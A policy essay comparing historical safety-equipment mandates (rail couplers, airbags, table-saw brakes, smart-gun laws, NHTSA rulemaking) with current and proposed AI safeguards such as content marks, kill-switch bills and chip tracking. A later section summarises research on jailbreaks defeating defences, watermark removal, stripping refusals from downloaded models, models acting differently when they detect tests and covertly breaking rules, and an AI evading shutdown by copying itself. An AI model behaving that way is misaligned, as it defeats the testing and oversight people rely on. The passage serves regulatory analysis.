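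When drivers go faster because they feel protected, they give up some of the device's safety benefit to make the car more useful. Railroads did the same when they used air brakes to run faster and heavier trains. This response can speed the spread of the technology that carries the equipment. It is a problem mainly when pedestrians or employees bear the extra risk.

### When each effect was stronger

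Safety equipment helped a technology most when it removed a limit on what the machine could do, as brakes and couplers did for trains. It probably also helped when customers feared a danger they could not check, as on steamboats, but there is less evidence for this. A law contributed to these gains only where, without one, companies would not have bought the equipment or customers would not have trusted it.

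Safety rules caused the most delay in nuclear construction, where requirements changed after work had begun and each delay added interest on billions of dollars. They slowed carmakers less because carmakers usually knew the requirements years ahead and could spread the cost over millions of cars. A standard that adds little cost to existing products can still block a new one if it requires a part that the new product doesn't need. Regulators can often remove that obstacle without making the standard less strict. The brake proposal, for example, would drop the pedal requirement but keep the required stopping distances.

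## How did companies respond, and did their response change the pace?

Companies that face an equipment mandate can fight it, shape it, delay it or try to profit from it, and they often do several of these at once.

| Response | Usual motive | Example | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing any rule | keep cheaper products on sale | makers of table saws | no federal rule after 22 years |
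| Asking for one national rule | build one design for every state | railroads under conflicting state coupler laws | probably faster |
| Writing the standard | keep current products legal, or make rivals change theirs | Master Car-Builders' coupler outline | faster, because different makes could couple |
| Promising to fit the device | head off a stricter rule | carmakers and automatic braking | faster for a basic device |
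| Suing | cancel or weaken the rule | truck antilock brakes, 1978 | production collapsed, though the brakes were faulty |
| Seeking extensions | put off the expense | railroads, 1898–1900 | deadline two years and seven months later |
| Profiting from a patent | sell to everyone the rule covers | SawStop's table saw | mixed |

The same response can speed up one rule and slow another. Lawsuits usually delay rules, but insurers, who pay for injuries, sued to save the airbag rule and won in 1983. Mashaw and Harfst found that NHTSA lost only one court case over a rule between the mid-1980s and 2015, to plaintiffs who thought the standard was too weak. Elevator makers helped write a code that spread their own safety devices but later had no provisions for elevators without machine rooms.

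### A saw that stops for a finger

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. SawStop, an American company, sells a saw that detects when the blade touches skin. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so contact changes an electrical signal and releases a brake. According to staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, the brake stops the blade and the saw pulls it below the table. The user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

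In April 2003 Stephen Gass and others associated with SawStop petitioned the commission to require this kind of protection on table saws, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). SawStop owned the patents, so a mandate would have pushed customers towards its saws or made rivals pay it for licences.

The commission began work on a rule in 2011 and proposed a performance standard in May 2017. When a probe standing in for a finger approached the spinning blade at one metre per second, the saw could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. At that speed, the saw would have had about 3.5 thousandths of a second to stop the blade or pull it away.

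The proposal did not specify a design, but SawStop's patents left rivals few ways to comply. Fine Homebuilding's *CPSC Proposes New Safety Rule for Tablesaws* (2017) reports a ruling that Bosch's competing saw, the REAXX, infringed SawStop's patent because it also detected flesh by capacitance, an electrical property that changes on contact. SawStop sped up adoption by selling the device, but it also slowed adoption by keeping out a competitor. In 2024, SawStop offered to give up one key patent if the rule took effect.

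Rival manufacturers opposed the rule through their trade group. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* warns that the price of a saw would more than double and that some manufacturers might leave the market. The commission estimated that redesigning and retooling would cost $100,000 to $700,000 for each model, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC Seeks Comments on Its Proposed Safety Standard Addressing Blade Contact Injuries* (2023). Spread over 50,000 saws, that is $2 to $14 each, but over 1,000 saws it is $100 to $700. Small manufacturers therefore stood to pay more per saw than large ones, even before the cost of the brake itself.

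The institute also argues that voluntary standards are making saws safer. This matters legally because the commission must rely on a voluntary standard if it deals adequately with a hazard. The industry's standard required a better blade guard, but the commission's analysis found no fall in injuries from 2010 to 2018, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. The commission estimated that its rule would prevent or lessen more than 49,000 injuries a year.

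The commission published a revised proposal in November 2023, announced in August 2025 that it would drop the rule, and withdrew it on 29 September 2025. Under its notice in the Federal Register (2025), any future attempt would need a new proposal. The acting chairman had described the group of rules he was dropping as "anti-competitive". For table saws, he was probably thinking of the patents, so the patents that gave SawStop a motive to seek a mandate also gave its opponents an argument against one.

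The device still spread because buyers can choose a SawStop, but the opposition kept it from people who buy cheaper saws and people who use a saw somebody else chose. Nobody can say how many of them would have it by now under an early rule, because manufacturers might have raised prices so much that people kept their old saws.

### A law that one sale could trigger

A smart gun, or personalised handgun, fires only for an authorised user, whom it recognises by, for example, a fingerprint or a ring containing a radio tag. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law meant to encourage manufacturers to develop smart guns. Once one went on retail sale anywhere in the United States, a countdown would begin, after which New Jersey's dealers could sell no other kind of handgun. The countdown was three years according to the New Jersey Legislature's *Statement to Senate, No. 101* (2019), but 30 months according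 to The Trace (2023), a news outlet that covers guns.

Opponents of New Jersey's law could put off its mandate indefinitely by preventing the first sale of a smart gun. Keeping one product out of the shops would have gained them little if the mandate had had a fixed date. Any company that brought out a smart gun would also be blamed for ending ordinary handgun sales in the whole state.

When the German company Armatix offered a pistol that worked only near a matching watch, two American gun shops announced they would sell it. Gun rights groups boycotted both shops, which also received death threats. The pistol was also a poor product, since people could defeat its lock with magnets. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) says that, as far as the board knows, Armatix never sold it in the United States. Colt, Remington and FN had all said they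 were working on smart guns, but they appear to have stopped, and the board does not know why.

Loretta Weinberg, a state senator who co-wrote the law, compared it to the rules for seat belts and airbags, but she came to see its flaws and campaigned for years to change it. In July 2019 New Jersey repealed the ban on ordinary handguns and set up a commission to approve smart guns. Within 60 days of the first approval, every dealer must offer at least one approved model alongside its other stock. Governor Phil Murphy, who signed the change, said the old law had allowed enormous pressure on manufacturers not to do the research, CBS News reported.

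The revised law has a milder form of the same problem. The commission agreed its technical criteria in 2023, according to *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized 'smart' handguns* from the New Jersey Attorney General's Office, but the first approval would require more than 300 gun shops to stock smart guns. Biofire, whose pistol recognises its owner's face and fingerprint, told The Trace that it would not apply for approval because it wants good relations with those shops. The gun industry's trade association still opposes telling retailers what to stock, according to GunsAmerica's *NJ Gun Stores Must Now Sell Smart Guns*.

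By June 2026 the Maryland board counted three smart guns on sale in the United States, all from small companies. The board thinks the timing somewhat supports Biofire's claim that mandates slow adoption, since little happened until New Jersey changed its law. I think there is good evidence that the law slowed the first sales, because the threats resulted directly from how it worked. The evidence is much weaker on how many people would have bought the guns. Batteries and sensors can fail when an owner needs to shoot, and Biofire's pistol costs at least $1,499. No major manufacturer has announced a smart gun in the seven years since the change, which suggests that the law was only one of their reasons for staying out.

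### Did large employers weaken early safety laws?

Large companies sometimes want a safety law because they may already meet it, while smaller competitors would have to spend money to comply. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, looked for signs of this in American factories and coal mines between 1869 and 1930. If large employers had obstructed the laws, we would expect states with larger workplaces to have adopted them later, required less and spent less on inspection. If they had used the laws to raise their rivals' costs, we would expect the opposite.

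In manufacturing, states with larger workplaces introduced factory inspectors sooner. Fishback estimated the chance that a state without inspectors would introduce them in a given year, allowing for unions, the number of workers and whether the state was in the South. An increase of about five workers in the average workplace, a common difference between states, raised that chance by roughly a quarter. The result is only modestly significant statistically. Large firms may have wanted the laws, or reformers may have pushed harder where firms were large. Unions did not bring factory inspection any sooner, which somewhat favours the first explanation.

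Employers in Washington State openly asked for a factory safety law in 1903, mainly to protect themselves in court. The state's judges had begun to limit the "assumption of risk" defence, as Congress had done for railroads in 1893. The new law let the state certify workplaces as safe, and several lower courts then allowed the defence again in those workplaces.

Coal operators behaved differently. The size of a state's mines had no clear effect on when it passed its first mining law, but it did affect enforcement. Between 1902 and 1930, an increase of 36 workers in the average mine was associated with 64 cents less inspection spending per miner, in 1967 dollars. In 1902, most states spent less than $2 per miner. States with larger mines also tended to have slightly fewer safety requirements, though the evidence for this is weaker.

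Large mines may cost less to inspect per worker, but other evidence suggests that the operators had influence. A committee dominated by large operators rewrote Colorado's law in 1913, and the new law largely matched what those operators already did. Pennsylvania's officials brought 489 prosecutions under the mining laws from 1908 to 1911, including 392 against mine workers and only 27 against superintendents. Ohio collected $400 in fines in 1911 under a law with supposedly strong penalties.

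Fishback suggests that coal operators found it easier to organise than manufacturers did. The mining laws covered a single industry, whose owners already had associations for dealing with unions. Factory laws covered many industries, few of which were harmed enough to lead the opposition. Some factory rules also protected women and children, so large manufacturers that no longer employed them could support rules that would burden rivals who still did.

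Coal operators delayed the laws' effect more than they delayed their passage. Fishback cites studies that link larger mine inspection budgets to lower accident rates, so a strict law would have done little for safety in a state with few inspectors. The years in which states passed their laws would not show these differences in enforcement.

### Delay inside government

Companies are only part of the reason that rules take so long. Mashaw and Harfst blame much of NHTSA's early difficulty on the courts, partly because companies could challenge a standard before anyone had tried to meet it. A safety campaigner told Congress that a car executive had once explained why the industry fought even minor rules. If companies tied the agency up in small matters, the executive said, "they never get to the big ones". The remark is second-hand, but the strategy makes sense for a company that wants to delay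 an expensive rule.

Judges were much more favorable to recalls than to safety standards. NHTSA could force a manufacturer to recall a model by showing that more than a trivial number of a safety-related part had failed, without proving why they failed or showing that anyone had crashed. The agency shifted its effort toward recalls, which rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. No major new safety standard took effect between 1974 and 1986.

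Recalls can't replace an equipment mandate, because they repair faulty parts on existing cars and do not add new devices. They also address a small share of the danger. A federal survey of 5,471 crashes attributed 130, or 2.4%, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those involved worn parts that no recall would have covered.

Other parts of government slowed the rules too. Mashaw and Harfst describe White House reviews that delayed proposals in the 1980s and 1990s, and a powerful House committee chairman who blocked attempts to revive the agency's rulemaking. The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed their account, telling a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data did not support the claims of a slowdown in rules and a surge in recalls.

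Congress has since ordered NHTSA to write particular rules, often with deadlines. By December 2024 the agency had completed 38 of the 57 rulemakings required by three laws, according to NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024): 17 of 21 from the 2012 law, 17 of 25 from 2015 and 4 of 11 from 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) gives the same total. An earlier count by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022), found only 6 of 22 rules finished by April 2022, all of them after their deadlines. But GAO counted 22 rules in the first two laws, where NHTSA counts 46 mandates, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

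A completed mandate does not always put a device in cars. One of the 38 required only an early notice asking for comments about stronger seatbacks. Another is the automatic braking rule, whose main deadline NHTSA now proposes to postpone.

NHTSA attributes its delays mostly to research, the time it takes to answer comments, and competing work. Sometimes Congress's wording also causes delay. Under the 2015 law, NHTSA had to require tyre pressure monitors that owners could reset after rotating their tyres or changing the size of their wheels, but that nobody could reset in a way that stopped them from detecting a badly underinflated tyre. Nine years later the agency was still working out how to meet both requirements.

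Delays inside government and requests from industry both slowed the warning for unbuckled rear seat belts, but most of the delay came before manufacturers had a final rule to contest. Congress called for the warning in 2012. NHTSA sought early comments in 2019, proposed a rule in 2023 and issued it in early 2025. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA has since relaxed the requirements after manufacturers asked for flexibility.

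NHTSA had completed 32 of the 57 mandates by December 2023 (NHTSA, 2024) and six more in the following year. At that rate, the remaining 19 would take until early 2028. They will probably take longer, because the agency's staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

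## Which AI safeguards are required or proposed, and are they like couplers and airbags?

Few AI rules require specific equipment the way Congress required automatic couplers on railroad cars in 1893. An ICC inspector could walk along a train and see whether each car had one. Most AI rules in force in December 2026 require a company to write a safety plan, run tests or report accidents, but let it choose its own safeguards. The main exceptions are rules on marking AI-generated content. Members of Congress have proposed shutdown controls and location checks on chips, which would be closer to the coupler requirement.

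A safety rule can require a device, a level of performance, a procedure or a disclosure. A procedure rule requires a company to take a step such as having an outsider test a product before sale, and a disclosure rule requires it to publish or report information. If Congress had only ordered railroads to publish their plans for preventing coupling deaths, some might have bought couplers as a result, but an inspector could not have checked compliance by looking at a train.

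| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main demand | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling rules | in force since September 2025 | visible labels and hidden metadata | device |
| EU AI Act, content marking | applies to new systems since August 2026 | marks that software can detect | performance |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | in force since August 2025 | tests, risk reduction, incident reports | procedure |
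| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | risk management, records, human oversight | mostly procedure |
| California AI Transparency Act | in force since August 2026 | hidden marks and a free detection tool | device |
| California SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | published safety framework, incident reports | disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | takes effect January 2027 | safety framework, incident reports | disclosure |
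| FRONTIER Act | bill | independent audits, incident reports | procedure and disclosure |
| MONITOR Act | bill | approval before release | procedure |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | government standards and evaluators | performance and procedure |
| AI Kill Switch Act | bill | ability to slow or shut down a system | performance |
| Chip Security Act | bill | a way to check where exported chips are | device or procedure |

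### Marks on AI-generated content

China's rule is the most like a design standard. Companies that generate text, pictures, sound or video with AI must put a label in the file's metadata, information stored alongside the content. Where the public might be misled, they must also add a label that people can see or hear. A national standard sets the details, such as requiring the characters in a picture's label to be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side. Social media platforms must look for the metadata and tell users what they find. A design standard makes sense here because the platform's software needs to find the label in the expected place, just as railroad workers needed to find the ladders on freight cars when those were standardized in 1910.

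The European Union's AI Act requires machine-readable, detectable marks on AI-generated content. The marks must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but the Act sets no numerical standard for any of these. The wording is about as open as the 1893 railroad law's requirement for a "sufficient number" of cars with brakes. The European Commission has had experts write a code of practice to fill in the details.

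In California, companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden mark in their output and offer a free tool that detects it. The tool only has to recognise content from the company's own generator. From 2028, makers of new phones and cameras sold in the state must let owners embed a hidden record of where a picture came from. This is probably the AI-related rule most like the airbag rule, since it applies to new units of a physical product and owners will keep using the old ones for years.

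### Plans, tests and reports

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law does not specify which safeguards the framework must contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe this approach, in which companies design the safeguards and the government checks their claims. It reports that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes an emerging consensus around writing and publishing safety frameworks.

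Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach as a way to gather evidence. Governments risk entrenching a bad policy if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. The railroad record gives this some support, because the ICC was counting couplers and brakes four years before Congress required them. Incident reports could similarly show lawmakers which safeguards fail and how often. But couplers were easy to count, while a company that fears bad publicity has a reason to define an incident narrowly.

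Many campaigners want more than disclosure. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders through Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking Congress to let the government set binding standards. The coalition called companies' transparency commitments a step forward that goes "only as far as tech companies will allow".

The EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models go somewhat further than California's. Developers must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but they can choose which safeguards to use.

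The EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed its rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, including elevators, from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. By contrast, NHTSA proposed to delay its automatic braking rule because the equipment was not good enough yet.

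### What Congress is considering

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. When its first sponsors introduced it in July, it required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

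Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, would have kept advanced AI out of commerce until it met criteria from an Energy Department testing programme (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Approval before release would be closer to the elevator system, where an official can refuse to let a particular installation run, than to the car system, where companies certify their own vehicles.

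The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to the law behind airbags. The government would set safety standards for models and place its own evaluators inside the companies. A sponsor's summary also lists civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The 1966 vehicle safety law likewise told an agency to write standards, without naming airbags or stability control. The first standards took effect about sixteen months later. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after eighteen months, and Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem given the pace of AI. Whether the Act would mandate equipment depends on standards that have not been written.

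The regulator could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, a power in the draft that has no counterpart in the older laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 paper by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related proposal. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would regulate the host technology itself, as if the ICC had told railroads how soon they could use a new locomotive.

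A month earlier, Anthropic was circulating a narrower draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The payment rule would not stop a lab from choosing a lenient evaluator, the same weakness elevator consultants see in Europe's private certifiers.

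Shutdown bills look more like equipment mandates. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). Senator John Kennedy planned a similar bill in September, though senators of both parties expected no action (Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The EU's delayed high-risk rules include a smaller requirement of this kind, that a human overseer be able to halt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

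A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers by stopping the programs and refusing new requests. An official could test this with a drill but would learn little about the case the bill's supporters fear most, in which a system has copied itself elsewhere or is working to avoid the shutdown order.

Federal officials have also acted without a new law. In a June 2026 order, President Trump asked developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing as in effect a formal version of the administration's current approach. A White House group had by then given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

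### Location checks on chips

The proposal to track AI chips started as an equipment mandate and became looser as it went through Congress. American export controls bar the most advanced chips from China, but smugglers try to evade them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a Georgetown University research centre, describes location checks on chips as a key proposal for improving enforcement.

The usual way to check a chip's location is a "ping", in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the key to a computer close to the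 server.

The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required exporters to have chips "outfitted" with location verification within 180 days. Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, allowed periodic audits or a company's own certifications instead. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 kept these alternatives and doubled the lead time to a year. Rehman, who has no legal background, adds that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so those being inspected could move incriminating items before the auditors arrive.

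If audits are cheaper than pings, most exporters will probably choose audits. Similarly, when a 1980s passive-restraint standard let carmakers choose, they installed many automatic seat belts and fewer airbags. The government would have few people to check the audits. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected the bill to add work equivalent to ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. By comparison, the ICC had 31 railroad inspectors in 1913.

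The Semiconductor Industry Association has also made a familiar argument about feasibility, calling the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says the chipmaker Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In the 1970s, the EPA had a better source on feasibility in the catalyst suppliers.

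The Chip Security Act could soon become law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The Act was one of three chip bills under consideration in November, so it is probably among them.

### Can an inspector test an AI safeguard?

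AI safeguards have few tests as clear as checking whether a coupler locks when two cars meet, or whether stability control meets a numerical pass mark. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says there is no agreed way to tell when a model becomes dangerous and no agreed set of safeguards for each level of risk. It proposes that federal agencies publish, within six months, a hazard scale modelled on those for nuclear sites and biology laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one proposed framework relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch.

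A refusal safeguard stops a model from helping someone make a weapon. An inspector could test it with 10,000 dangerous requests. If the model refused them all, the inspector could be 95% confident that the safeguard fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such requests. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests could still answer up to 300 of them. The calculation assumes that the inspector's requests resemble the real ones, but an attacker will look for the unusual wording that works and then use it every time.

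In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Jailbreaks are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The earlier tests had mostly used known attacks.

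A usable test might instead measure the effort needed to break a safeguard. Laboratories rate safes by how many minutes an expert with tools needs to break in, and nobody expects a safe to be unbreakable. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system they had tested. But finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A regulator could set a performance standard of this kind, such as requiring that ten expert teams each fail to find a jailbreak in 100 hours. The result would go out of date as attackers shared new methods, so the regulator would have to repeat the test.

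Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed language models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for people. Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one of them, but part of the improvement came from the models recognising that they were being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more commonly tell tests from real use, which makes testing before release harder.

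The car industry had this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. Regulators caught the company after researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. With AI, this kind of deception can happen without any engineer intending it. The equivalent of a road test would be to monitor the model in ordinary use.

Content marks are easier to test because software either finds the mark or doesn't, but they are fragile. A screenshot discards a picture's metadata. Watermarks, which alter the picture itself, survive longer, but Kassis and Hengartner (2025) built an attack that can remove them and requires no knowledge of how they work. It cut the detection rate of the sturdiest watermark they tested to 43%.

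A rule can be useful even if there is no test for meeting it. The ICC could not enforce the original brake rule, but most railroads fitted air brakes anyway. Without one, though, a rule requiring approval before release would be only as strict as the people doing the evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

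### How quickly a safeguard reaches users

A mandated safety device can take more than thirty years to reach 95% of cars on the road, mostly because people keep old cars. A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can change a safeguard for every user in an afternoon. The share of new systems with the safeguard is then nearly equal to the share of all systems in use that have it, and retrofitting costs little beyond the engineering.

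A company can also weaken a hosted model's filter as quickly as it added it, perhaps because customers complain about refusals. A hosted model would therefore need repeated checks, whereas an airbag stays in the car and needs only one certificate at the time of sale.

Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those copies, and a user can retrain a model to remove its refusals. Old cars are eventually scrapped, but copied files do not wear out, so a rule that came into force after a dangerous model's release would not affect the copies already downloaded. Lead time therefore matters more for these models than it did for cars, and a phase-in would be riskier.

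Chips are in between. They are physical goods that stay in use for years, so a rule on new exports does not affect existing ones. But the committee's text would allow a software mechanism, which exporters might be able to add to some chips later.

### A design that keeps changing

The couplers that railroads fitted thirty years after Janney's coupler of 1873 still resembled it. AI changes so quickly that even a law's definition of the systems it covers can become outdated. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a full shutdown capability in models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, cites a projection that training at that scale would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost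 would have dropped below $100 million in about sixteen months, and the bill would no longer have covered models just above the computing threshold. The state could have changed the computing threshold but not the dollar one.

SB 53 avoids part of the problem by using a company's revenue instead of the cost of training. However, it keeps the computing threshold, and Newsom had warned in 2024 that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. Elevator codes took about a decade to go out of date, but an AI rule that required one kind of filter might be out of date within a year or two. That is a good reason for lawmakers to prefer procedures, even though they are harder to inspect.

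### Makers, compatibility and attackers

The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier AI labs and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Twenty carmakers agreed to a voluntary commitment on automatic braking, and five labs should find it easier to agree. But anyone who modifies a downloaded model is in effect a developer too, and no regulator could inspect them all.

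Most AI safeguards work alone, as airbags do. Content marks are more like couplers, because a platform has to read marks from many generators. They also need wide adoption before a missing mark is good evidence that a picture is not AI-made. If half the pictures on a site come from AI and generators mark half of those, an unmarked picture still has a one in three chance of being AI-made. If they mark nine tenths, the chance falls to about one in eleven. Different marking rules in China, Europe and California could cause the same trouble as the state coupler laws of the 1880s. Differences between disclosure laws matter less, since a company can usually publish one document that satisfies them all.

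The largest difference from the older cases is that some people want the safeguard to fail. Few drivers want their own airbags disabled, but someone trying to build a weapon with an AI system's help will try to get round its refusals, and will go to another system if that doesn't work. Suppose a share p of equally capable AI systems have a working safeguard, and an attacker who can use any of them tries m at random. The chance that all m have the safeguard is pᵐ, just as the chance that both cars in a pair had the new coupler was p². At 90% adoption, an attacker who tried ten systems would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one without a safeguard. The last few systems without a safeguard therefore matter far more than the last few cars without an airbag.

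Some of those systems will come from other countries. A car sold in the United States has to meet American standards whoever made it, and a foreign railroad couldn't compete for freight between Chicago and Omaha. An AI developer can serve customers in other countries over the internet, or publish model weights for them to download. The EU and California apply their rules to foreign companies that offer models there, but neither controls what a developer abroad does inside its laboratory. The chip bills are partly an attempt to address this by controlling the one part of the technology that still has to be physically shipped.

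## Would mandated safeguards slow the adoption of AI?

European businesses have taken up AI quickly while the European Union has been adding rules. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, though a slightly wider definition of AI accounts for part of the increase. In Germany the share rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the national statistics office. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so this growth is little evidence of how those rules will affect adoption.

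### The case that safeguards would slow AI

Delaying a useful AI system can lead to deaths it would have prevented. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, argues that premature legislation could mean missing out on AI's benefits, partly because human decisions made without AI are far from perfect. Suppose an AI system that reads medical scans would prevent 1,000 deaths a year once hospitals used it widely. A rule that delayed it by a year would be worth having only if it prevented more than 1,000 deaths. For a one-week delay, the figure would be about 20.

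Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small companies. If testing, records and audits cost every developer $5 million a year, they would take 10% of revenue from a company with $50 million in sales and 0.05% from one with $10 billion. The large company might even gain if the costs drove out the smaller one. Critics of California's SB 1047 made a similar argument and added that fear of liability would discourage developers from publishing their models. SB 53 avoids much of this problem with its $500 million revenue threshold, since $5 million would be less than 1% of revenue for any company above it.

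A rule can also keep today's methods in place, as elevator codes did with the machine room. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives a reason to expect this: regulators who face an unfamiliar danger tend to choose a remedy that worked on a familiar one.

Finally, if safeguards slow American adoption of AI, rival countries may not slow theirs. The Hoover Institution compares American regulation of AI with China's resistance to railroads and factories in the nineteenth century, after which other powers outmatched China economically and militarily.

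### The case that safeguards would help, or hardly matter

Buyers who distrust a product may buy more of it if someone they trust has checked it. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) describes the AI Act and the EU's data protection law as ensuring safety "while supporting uptake". A single national rule could also replace conflicting state rules, as American railroads wanted for couplers in the 1880s.

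A mandate also removes the competitive disadvantage of adding a safeguard first. Suppose a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions also refuses some harmless ones, and a company that adds it alone loses 3% of its customers to a rival. If the law requires both companies to add it, neither loses customers to the other. The waiting period that Dario Amodei has proposed for much stronger models would work similarly, because it would bind every lab.

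The trust argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. An office that uses AI to draft letters benefits from a check that the software won't leak its files or misjudge its job applicants, but it wouldn't notice any benefit from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a virus. So even if a lack of trust is holding businesses back, a rule against catastrophic misuse might do little to reassure them.

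### Arguments from history

Writers on AI often cite older technologies, and several of their examples fit the history poorly. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* that governments should regulate a technology's effects and not the technology itself. He writes that Americans regulated the effects of railroads, such as rates and worker safety, but not tracks and switches. But Congress protected railroad workers by regulating equipment. It required couplers and brakes in 1893 and had the Interstate Commerce Commission set ladder dimensions in 1910.

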